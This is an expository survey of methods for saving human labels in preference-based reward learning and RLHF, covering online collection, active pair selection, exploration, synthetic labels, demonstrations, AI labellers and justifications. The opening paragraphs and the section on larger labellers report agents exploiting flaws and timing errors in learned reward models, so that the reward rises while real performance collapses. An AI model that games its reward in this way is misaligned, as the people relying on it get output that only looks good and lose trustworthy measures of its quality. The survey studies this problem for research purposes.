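The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's scores rose during training while the game scores collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

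Agents can exploit poor timing in a reward model. The reward models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they could give reward slightly before or after the event that earned it. An agent might then collect the learned reward repeatedly without completing the event.

With online collection, annotators can correct such a mistake once the behaviour becomes common enough to appear in their clips. Performance still fell temporarily in some online runs, especially when the labels contained errors, but the researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. Labels on the original agent's clips had corrected the weaknesses that agent found, but a new agent can find others. A project that reuses a reward model to train a new agent should therefore budget for more comparisons.

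### Spreading the questions over training

Early answers give the agent a useful reward sooner, while later ones cover its new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues balanced the two by asking less often as training went on, roughly halving the number of questions per time step each time the total number of steps doubled.

Ibarz and colleagues asked 500 questions before the main training began and spread the other 6,300 over 50 million steps. They made the rate of asking roughly proportional to

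5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of steps so far. By the end, the rate had fallen to an eleventh of its starting value. About half of the 6,300 questions came in the first 12 million steps.

Online collection doesn't require constant attention from annotators. In the experiments with people, contractors labelled a new set of clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between sets.

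Lee and colleagues compared three schedules for collecting the same total number of perfect synthetic labels. The first asked equally many questions in every session, the second started with twice as many and decreased, and the third started with half as many and increased. In most tasks, neither changing schedule did much better than the constant one. All three schedules collected answers during training, so this result doesn't contradict the failures with early labels. It suggests that fine-tuning the schedule is a low priority once a project spreads its questions over training.

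### Four ways to train on 200,000 prompts

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both which pairs to ask about and when to ask, using a language model. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from written examples but not from comparisons. They trained it on 200,000 different prompts, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and kept another 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for final testing.

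Each training prompt produced one comparison between two responses. The labeller was a program based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its answers arrived in batches of 64. The paper compares four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects every answer on responses from the original model, then trains a reward model, and finally trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches, or 25,600 answers. It retrains both models from their starting points on all the answers so far, then collects the next answers on the new model's responses.
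- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. For each prompt, it writes 16 responses and asks about two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but chooses the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

Periodic RLHF takes more computation as updates become more frequent. With eight rounds, the reward model trains on about 14,400 batches in total, compared with 3,125 for offline RLHF. Halving the period would raise this to about 27,200. Online RLHF avoids this by adjusting the existing models instead of starting again.

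The researchers measured success by win rate, which here means the average probability that the labeller prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

### Keeping online training stable

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues found that going back to an earlier version of the model or making smaller updates could prevent the collapse, but both gave worse results than their solution, which they call an affirmative nudge.

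To update the language model, the program takes two responses and lets the reward model predict the probability p that the first one wins. It changes the first response's probability in proportion to

p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is the nudge, a small positive number. It then does the same with the responses in reverse order. If p is 0.8 and there is no nudge, the signals are +0.30 for the better response and −0.30 for the worse one. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25.

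The nudge therefore favours the responses that the language model wrote. One possible reason it helps is that lowering a response's probability raises the probability of other text, which the reward model may never have scored. A separate penalty discourages sudden changes by keeping the language model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

The reward model also mattered. Updating the language model directly from the answers, without a reward model, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of the online method.

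### A hundred reward models for the price of one

Choosing informative comparisons requires an estimate of where the reward model is uncertain. Training 100 separate models of this size would be impractical, so Asghari and colleagues attached 100 pairs of small networks to one large shared network, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

One network in each pair keeps its random starting weights, and the other learns from the answers. Each pair's reward estimate is the main model's score plus the outputs of both small networks. At first, the random networks make the 100 estimates differ. As answers arrive, the trainable networks learn to offset these differences, so the estimates should converge for familiar kinds of response and continue to differ for unfamiliar ones.

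Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. The program calculates 100 predictions of the answer for each pair, then selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues used the same principle with three models, but their estimate of the variance was much less precise.

In the paper's example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The program's least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. Its most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the answer shows which judgement is correct. Choosing pairs at random would sometimes use a label on a pair like the first.

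### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000, a measured gain of more than ten times. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, so the experiment could not directly measure a much larger gain at this point on the curve.

The paper also predicts that a million labels collected with the new method would match a billion collected offline. This thousandfold gain comes from fitting the following curve to each algorithm's results and extending it:

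win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b describes how quickly the remaining shortfall from 100% shrinks. If b₁ is the value for the new method and b₂ the value for offline RLHF, the gain grows in proportion to

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

The gain rises from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. The prediction therefore depends on the two curves keeping these slopes far beyond the data. It extends the new method's curve to 5 times the largest number of labels tested, and the offline curve to 5,000 times that number.

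The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If the new method levels off at a lower win rate, the gain will be smaller than predicted. If offline RLHF levels off first, no number of labels will bring it up to the new method's win rate, and the ratio between their label counts will be undefined. The tenfold gain is strong evidence that the method saves labels in this setting, but the thousandfold gain is a hypothesis about much larger experiments.

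### How much comes from timing and how much from selection

Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring very large gains. In their plots, all three alternatives do much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration does best. But they quantify only the full method's gain, so the paper doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving came from each part.

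The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration isolates fairly well the effect of how pairs are chosen. The other main difference is that information-directed exploration uses a reward model with a more complex final part, which the researchers found did not help the other algorithms.

Online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in several ways. It collects answers on new responses, it uses the nudge, and it trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses instead of random pairs. Some of the apparent benefit of online collection may come from the last two differences. Comparing with periodic RLHF at 20,000 labels can't show how much, because periodic RLHF makes its first update only after 25,600.

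According to the paper, previous work on active methods for language models reported gains of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts. As a rough estimate, if selection contributed a similar factor here, the other changes would also account for a factor of two to five.

### When the labeller is a larger reward model

The same program answered the training questions and judged the final win rates, so the tenfold gain is a reduction in the labels needed to score well with that program. If the program overrates some quality, a more efficient method will learn to exploit that mistake with fewer labels, and the win rate will rise as if the responses had improved. Only people's judgements of the final responses could reveal the problem.

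The judge's larger size makes the test more realistic, but its reliability still varies between pairs only through the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. People may find the selected pairs harder than random ones. If each selected pair took twice as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels would be only a fivefold saving in time. If people also made more mistakes on those pairs, the saving would shrink further.

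Waiting for human answers would probably be manageable. Twenty thousand labels make up about 313 batches of 64. Long, difficult responses took an average of 419 seconds to label in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. If 64 people labelled each batch in parallel at that pace, the labelling would take about 36 hours of working time. In practice it would take longer, because each update has to wait for the slowest annotator.

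The results will be hard for outsiders to reproduce exactly, because the prompts come from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to repeat the experiments.

### When random choice is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about active selection in online DPO, where the comparisons are between the language model's own latest responses. At the same label budgets, the paper compares random choice with a method that first selects cases where the language model is uncertain, then filters the pairs by the difference in predicted reward between the two responses.

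One explanation it considers is that modern language models already provide good candidates. If a model's own responses are varied and relevant, a random pair may be nearly as informative as a selected one. Selecting pairs would then add little once a project collects its answers online.

This doesn't directly contradict the tenfold gain, because much of that gain may come from online collection, which both arms of the DPO experiment had. The selection methods also differ. A language model's uncertainty about what to write differs from uncertainty about what people prefer. The model may give similar probabilities to two equally good openings, and comparing them would provide very little information about preferences. Asghari and colleagues measured uncertainty about the preference itself with 100 reward estimates, and their method may depend on those estimates.

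## Getting more from each answer

Besides choosing better pairs, a project can save human labels by making better use of the agent's experience, taking labels from other sources, or asking questions whose answers carry more information. Most measured savings are twofold to fivefold, though some are smaller when measured in human time instead of labels. Each method also introduces its own errors.

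### Exploring before the first question

An untrained robot moves at random, so its first clips mostly show it twitching on the floor. Answers about those clips teach the reward model little about walking. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 time steps before anyone answers a question. During this period, the robot earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

bonus = ln(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

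A state here is the list of the robot's measurements, such as its joint angles. The bonus rises with the distance to the neighbour, from −2.3 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.7 at a distance of 2. The robot learns to move in many different ways, so the first clips differ enough for the annotator to choose between them.

PEBBLE also stores past time steps and trains on them repeatedly, whereas the 2017 algorithms learned only from recent behaviour. The stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores all the stored steps after every update. A new batch of answers therefore immediately changes what the agent learns from all its stored experience. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar on Atari by recalculating rewards each time the agent drew on stored experience.

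Lee and colleagues tested both parts on Quadruped with 1,400 synthetic labels, averaging over ten runs. Rescoring significantly improved performance, and exploring first improved both learning speed and the final result. Exploring first also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on Quadruped and Walker. Because these tests kept the number of labels fixed, they don't show how many labels each part saves. The closest evidence of a saving is that PEBBLE succeeded with 1,400 labels while the rebuilt 2017 method fell short with 2,100, but part of that difference may come from the underlying reinforcement learning algorithms.

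The exploration bonus can fail because it rewards all unfamiliar states equally. A robot arm can earn it by waving through empty space without touching the door it will have to open. Rescoring is also risky because a mistake in the reward model affects every stored step until the next update.

### Cropping clips and trusting confident guesses

One way *SURF* (2022) creates extra training data for the reward model is to crop both clips in a labelled pair and keep the label. There are 11 ways to cut a 40-step piece from a 50-step clip, so one answer can produce 121 slightly different pairs. This makes it harder for the network to memorise particular clips, but it adds no new evidence about what the annotator wants. Cropping can also remove the reason for the answer. If the annotator rejected a clip because the robot stumbled for a single step at a random point, a fifth of the crops, on average,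 will leave the stumble out, and the reward model will learn to give lower reward to the normal steps that remain.

The second way is to let the reward model label pairs that nobody has judged. SURF keeps only the labels whose confidence is above a threshold. A single confident label has little effect, because the slope of the loss is only 0.05 when the model gives the chosen clip a 95% chance of being preferred. But thousands of them can make the model more consistent across the agent's behaviour. The threshold doesn't remove confident mistakes, and each round of training reinforces them.

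Self-labelling may also suit some tasks better than others. Ibarz and colleagues tried a different method of learning from unlabelled Atari screens. It reduced the number of labels needed only slightly and made training less stable. They couldn't tell whether this was because of how Atari games look or something about learning rewards in general.

### Recordings of an expert

An annotator who gives 750 answers an hour supplies at most 750 bits of information in that time. An expert who plays for an hour demonstrates thousands of decisions and shows the agent parts of the game it might never reach by itself.

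Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert in three ways. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, with a penalty whenever it failed to value the expert's action above the alternatives by a set margin. The recorded steps then stayed permanently in the agent's stored experience. In some runs, the program also paired clips of the agent's early play with random clips from the recordings and automatically labeled the recorded clips as better. The 500 initial comparisons produced 1,000 extra labels this way.

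According to the paper, recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Q\*bert, agents did better with recordings and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. That is a sixfold saving in labels but only about a threefold saving in time, because the recordings also took time to make. They contain 75,472 steps at 15 per second, or about 1.4 hours of play. Adding 1.5 hours for the labels gives 2.9 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for 6,800 labels. Fewer recordings might have been enough, since a fifth of them, usually a single playthrough, improved performance significantly across the games that benefited.

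Imitating the expert hurts the agent's performance when the expert plays badly, as on Enduro, where the expert averaged only 641 points. Gradually removing the imitation penalty improved results on Enduro but worsened them on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance.

Automatic labels have a similar weakness, because they are wrong whenever the agent's clip is better than the expert's. They helped on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but hurt on Breakout, where the expert never tunnelled behind the wall. Recordings also have to match what the agent sees. When the researchers accidentally blacked out the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's view, the agent's results fell to zero on the games that relied most on recordings.

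### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

A language model's internal activity can contain information about quality that doesn't show in its answers. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, use this information to spread a few human labels over a large dataset:

1. The language model reads the preferred and rejected responses from 500 labelled pairs, and the program records the activations in its middle layers.
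2. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those activations, learns to tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones.
3. The probe labels up to 50,000 pairs that nobody has judged.
4. The language model trains on the probe's labels with DPO or a similar method.

The researchers compared the probe method with ordinary DPO on different numbers of Anthropic's human labels. Another language model judged the results. The table shows the percentages of comparisons the probe method won and lost; the rest were ties.

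| Language model | Against 500 labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 |

For four of the five models, 500 labels and a probe worked as well as 1,000 to 2,500 ordinary labels, or two to five times as many. For Gemma, they worked only as well as some number below 1,000.

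The 50,000 labels contain no new evidence about what people want. They probably help because the language model already distinguishes better responses from worse ones internally, and the extra training teaches it to act on that distinction. The labels are also very noisy, with an accuracy of 57% to 62% on Anthropic's data. If the errors were random, a label with 60% accuracy would carry about 4% of the information in a correct one, so 50,000 would be equivalent to about 2,000 correct labels. This is close to the measured value, but partly by luck, because a probe repeats the same kinds of mistake.

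Training on all 50,000 original labels with DPO was clearly better than training on the probe's labels. The probe's labels did much better with IPO, a related method meant to resist overfitting. On Anthropic's data, the largest model trained on them with IPO won 85% of its comparisons against a model trained on the original labels. But on the other two datasets in the study, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels at every model size, so good results with IPO are weak evidence that the probe's labels were accurate.

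Asking a language model for its preference requires no human labels, but it didn't work on Anthropic's data, where five models with up to 14 billion parameters matched the human labels only 47% to 51% of the time. The largest model reached 90% on another dataset, so an AI judge may be a good substitute for people on some questions and useless on others.

An AI judge may be least reliable for people whose preferences differ from those in its training. Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many backgrounds. The language models' activations separated the responses these people liked from those they disliked, but after standard preference training the separation was much weaker or absent.

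### Vision-language models as robot labellers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can compare pictures of a robot when given a short description of the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used two fairly small ones, with 16 and 8 billion parameters, to answer all the comparisons in seven simulated tasks.

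The accuracy test compared every combination of 100 images per task, in both orders. The models were right 75% of the time for opening a microwave and 70% for turning on a burner, but only 48% for opening a drawer or a door, which is no better than chance. The larger model also favoured whichever image came second. For opening a window, it chose the first image in only 639 of 10,000 questions. A model that picks the same image in both orders must pick the first image once, so the larger model could have been consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images, or 13%.

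Errors like these can do serious damage when the learned scores serve directly as rewards. If a picture of the gripper near a button scores 0.6, an agent can earn 0.6 at every step by hovering there and never pressing it. Müller and Kudenko instead reward the change in score:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is the learned score, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.9, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 1, moving from a score of 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.4, moving back loses 0.4, and staying at the same score earns nothing. This form of reward, called potential-based shaping, doesn't change which policy is best, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't make the wrong behaviour optimal.

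The experiments were consistent with this. Adding the scores directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks, while potential-based shaping helped on all five. On the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, shaping still did slightly better than no shaping. In a separate test with labels of controlled accuracy, learning sped up once 60% were correct.

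The method needed no human comparisons, but only because the environment already rewarded reaching the goal. For a backflip, or anything else that no program can recognise, the comparisons would also have to define the goal, and labelling errors would again affect which behaviour counts as best. The models compared still images, which don't show speed or smoothness.

### Choosing the best of several

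An annotator can choose the best of N responses instead of the better of two. The training pair then consists of the winner and either a random loser or the worst response. A choice among 16 responses carries up to four bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* tested this on language-model responses, with an existing reward model as the labeller. Choosing the best of 16 responses for each of 2,048 prompts gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary comparisons. This took a quarter as many training pairs but twice as many responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). A human labeller would have to read all of them, so for text the method could take longer than ordinary comparisons. It saves time only if choosing the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as choosing between two, which is more plausible for pictures that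 people can judge at a glance.

Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, in four rounds of 8, 4, 2 and 1. For 2,048 prompts, that would be 30,720 comparisons. The paper gives a lower figure of at most log₂ N comparisons to find the best of N responses, or four for 16, but this is the number of rounds rather than the number of comparisons.

A larger N helps at first because it makes the winner's advantage clearer. Suppose A is better than 90% of the responses a model writes, and B is better than 60%. In a simplified version of the method, where the program draws the loser separately, the fitted reward gap is approximately

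(N − 1) ln(0.9/0.6)

The gap is 0.4 when N is 2 and 6.1 when N is 16. A reward model can make a larger error when N is 16 and still get the order right. But the gap depends on N as well as on how much better A is, so it is a poor guide to how much people care about the difference.

A larger N also leaves out comparisons between weak responses. With two random responses, both are from the worse half a quarter of the time. With 16, all of them are from the worse half only once in 65,536 sets. The reward model therefore gets almost no direct evidence about which of two bad responses is worse. In a test on artificial data, larger values of N were more accurate with few training pairs, but N = 2 caught up by about 8,000 pairs and was up to 10 percentage points better than N = 8 at 131,000. On the real responses, N = 2 caught up but didn't do better.

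The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, a small N when they are plentiful, and a mix of responses suited to the task. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses to the sets improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. Low-scoring responses help because they fill the range between harmful and acceptable answers, where the reward model's accuracy matters most.

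### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare two groups of clips at once. A program arranges the clips in a tree by similarity, and the annotator selects two branches, removes any clips that don't fit, and chooses the better group. If the groups contain eight and five clips, the program makes eight training pairs, so every clip appears at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs often led to policies that stopped improving too early.

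Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning taught Hopper to move forward, spending 21 minutes with the group tool and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The trained policies averaged 1,043 points with groups and 648 with pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also found the group tool more demanding.

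As with pairs taken from a ranking, the extra labels aren't independent, and a simulation with six tasks suggests that this matters. When every method had the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the program led to significantly worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated person did slightly better than pairs, though not significantly. That simulated person knew the true reward of each group and covered the whole range from bad to good, which real annotators can do only approximately. The saving therefore depends on how well people choose the groups. The researchers also recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round, so the method may not suit the wide variety of responses that a language model can write.

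### Asking for the reason

A plain preference doesn't show whether the rejected clip was dangerous or just slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), annotators first say whether each clip is safe, and give a preference only if both are. The paper uses a car-racing game in which driving onto the grass counts as unsafe.

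The label depends on the reason for the preference. If one clip is unsafe, the safe one gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the preferred one gets 0.75. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap widens. The reward model therefore learns a much lower reward for leaving the road than for driving slowly.

To collect clips, a person drove for about five minutes in a learned simulator, a network trained on earlier recordings to predict what happens next. A previous method, which generated informative clips by optimisation, kept the person waiting about four hours for 75 clips. The researchers then timed the answers:

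| Type of question | Seconds per answer | Time for 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 7.1 | 59 minutes |
| Preference, with ties allowed | 7.4 | 62 minutes |
| Preference with a justification | 7.9 | 66 minutes |

After 20 minutes of feedback, plain preferences produced considerably better driving than ratings of single moments. But they had no obvious effect on how often the car drove onto the grass. With 500 answers and justifications, the car left the road significantly less often than with either kind of plain preference, the basic version or the one that allowed ties. Each answer took about 11% longer than in the basic version. The car also drove more cautiously and scored lower, significantly so compared with the version that allowed ties.

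The researchers' choice of 1 and 0.75 as labels partly determines how cautious the car becomes. When both labels are 1, the method is effectively the same as learning from plain preferences. The questions also don't capture severity. If both clips are unsafe, the program records a tie, so briefly touching the grass counts the same as spinning off the track.

Justifications make some mistakes less harmful and others more important. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, performance fell sharply with plain preferences but only a little with justifications, because those answers had less influence. When they changed answers about pairs that contained unsafe driving, every method eventually failed. With justifications, the car still stayed off the grass fairly well with up to 10% of these answers wrong, but not with more than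 15%. A project that collects justifications should therefore concentrate its quality checks on the answers about safety.
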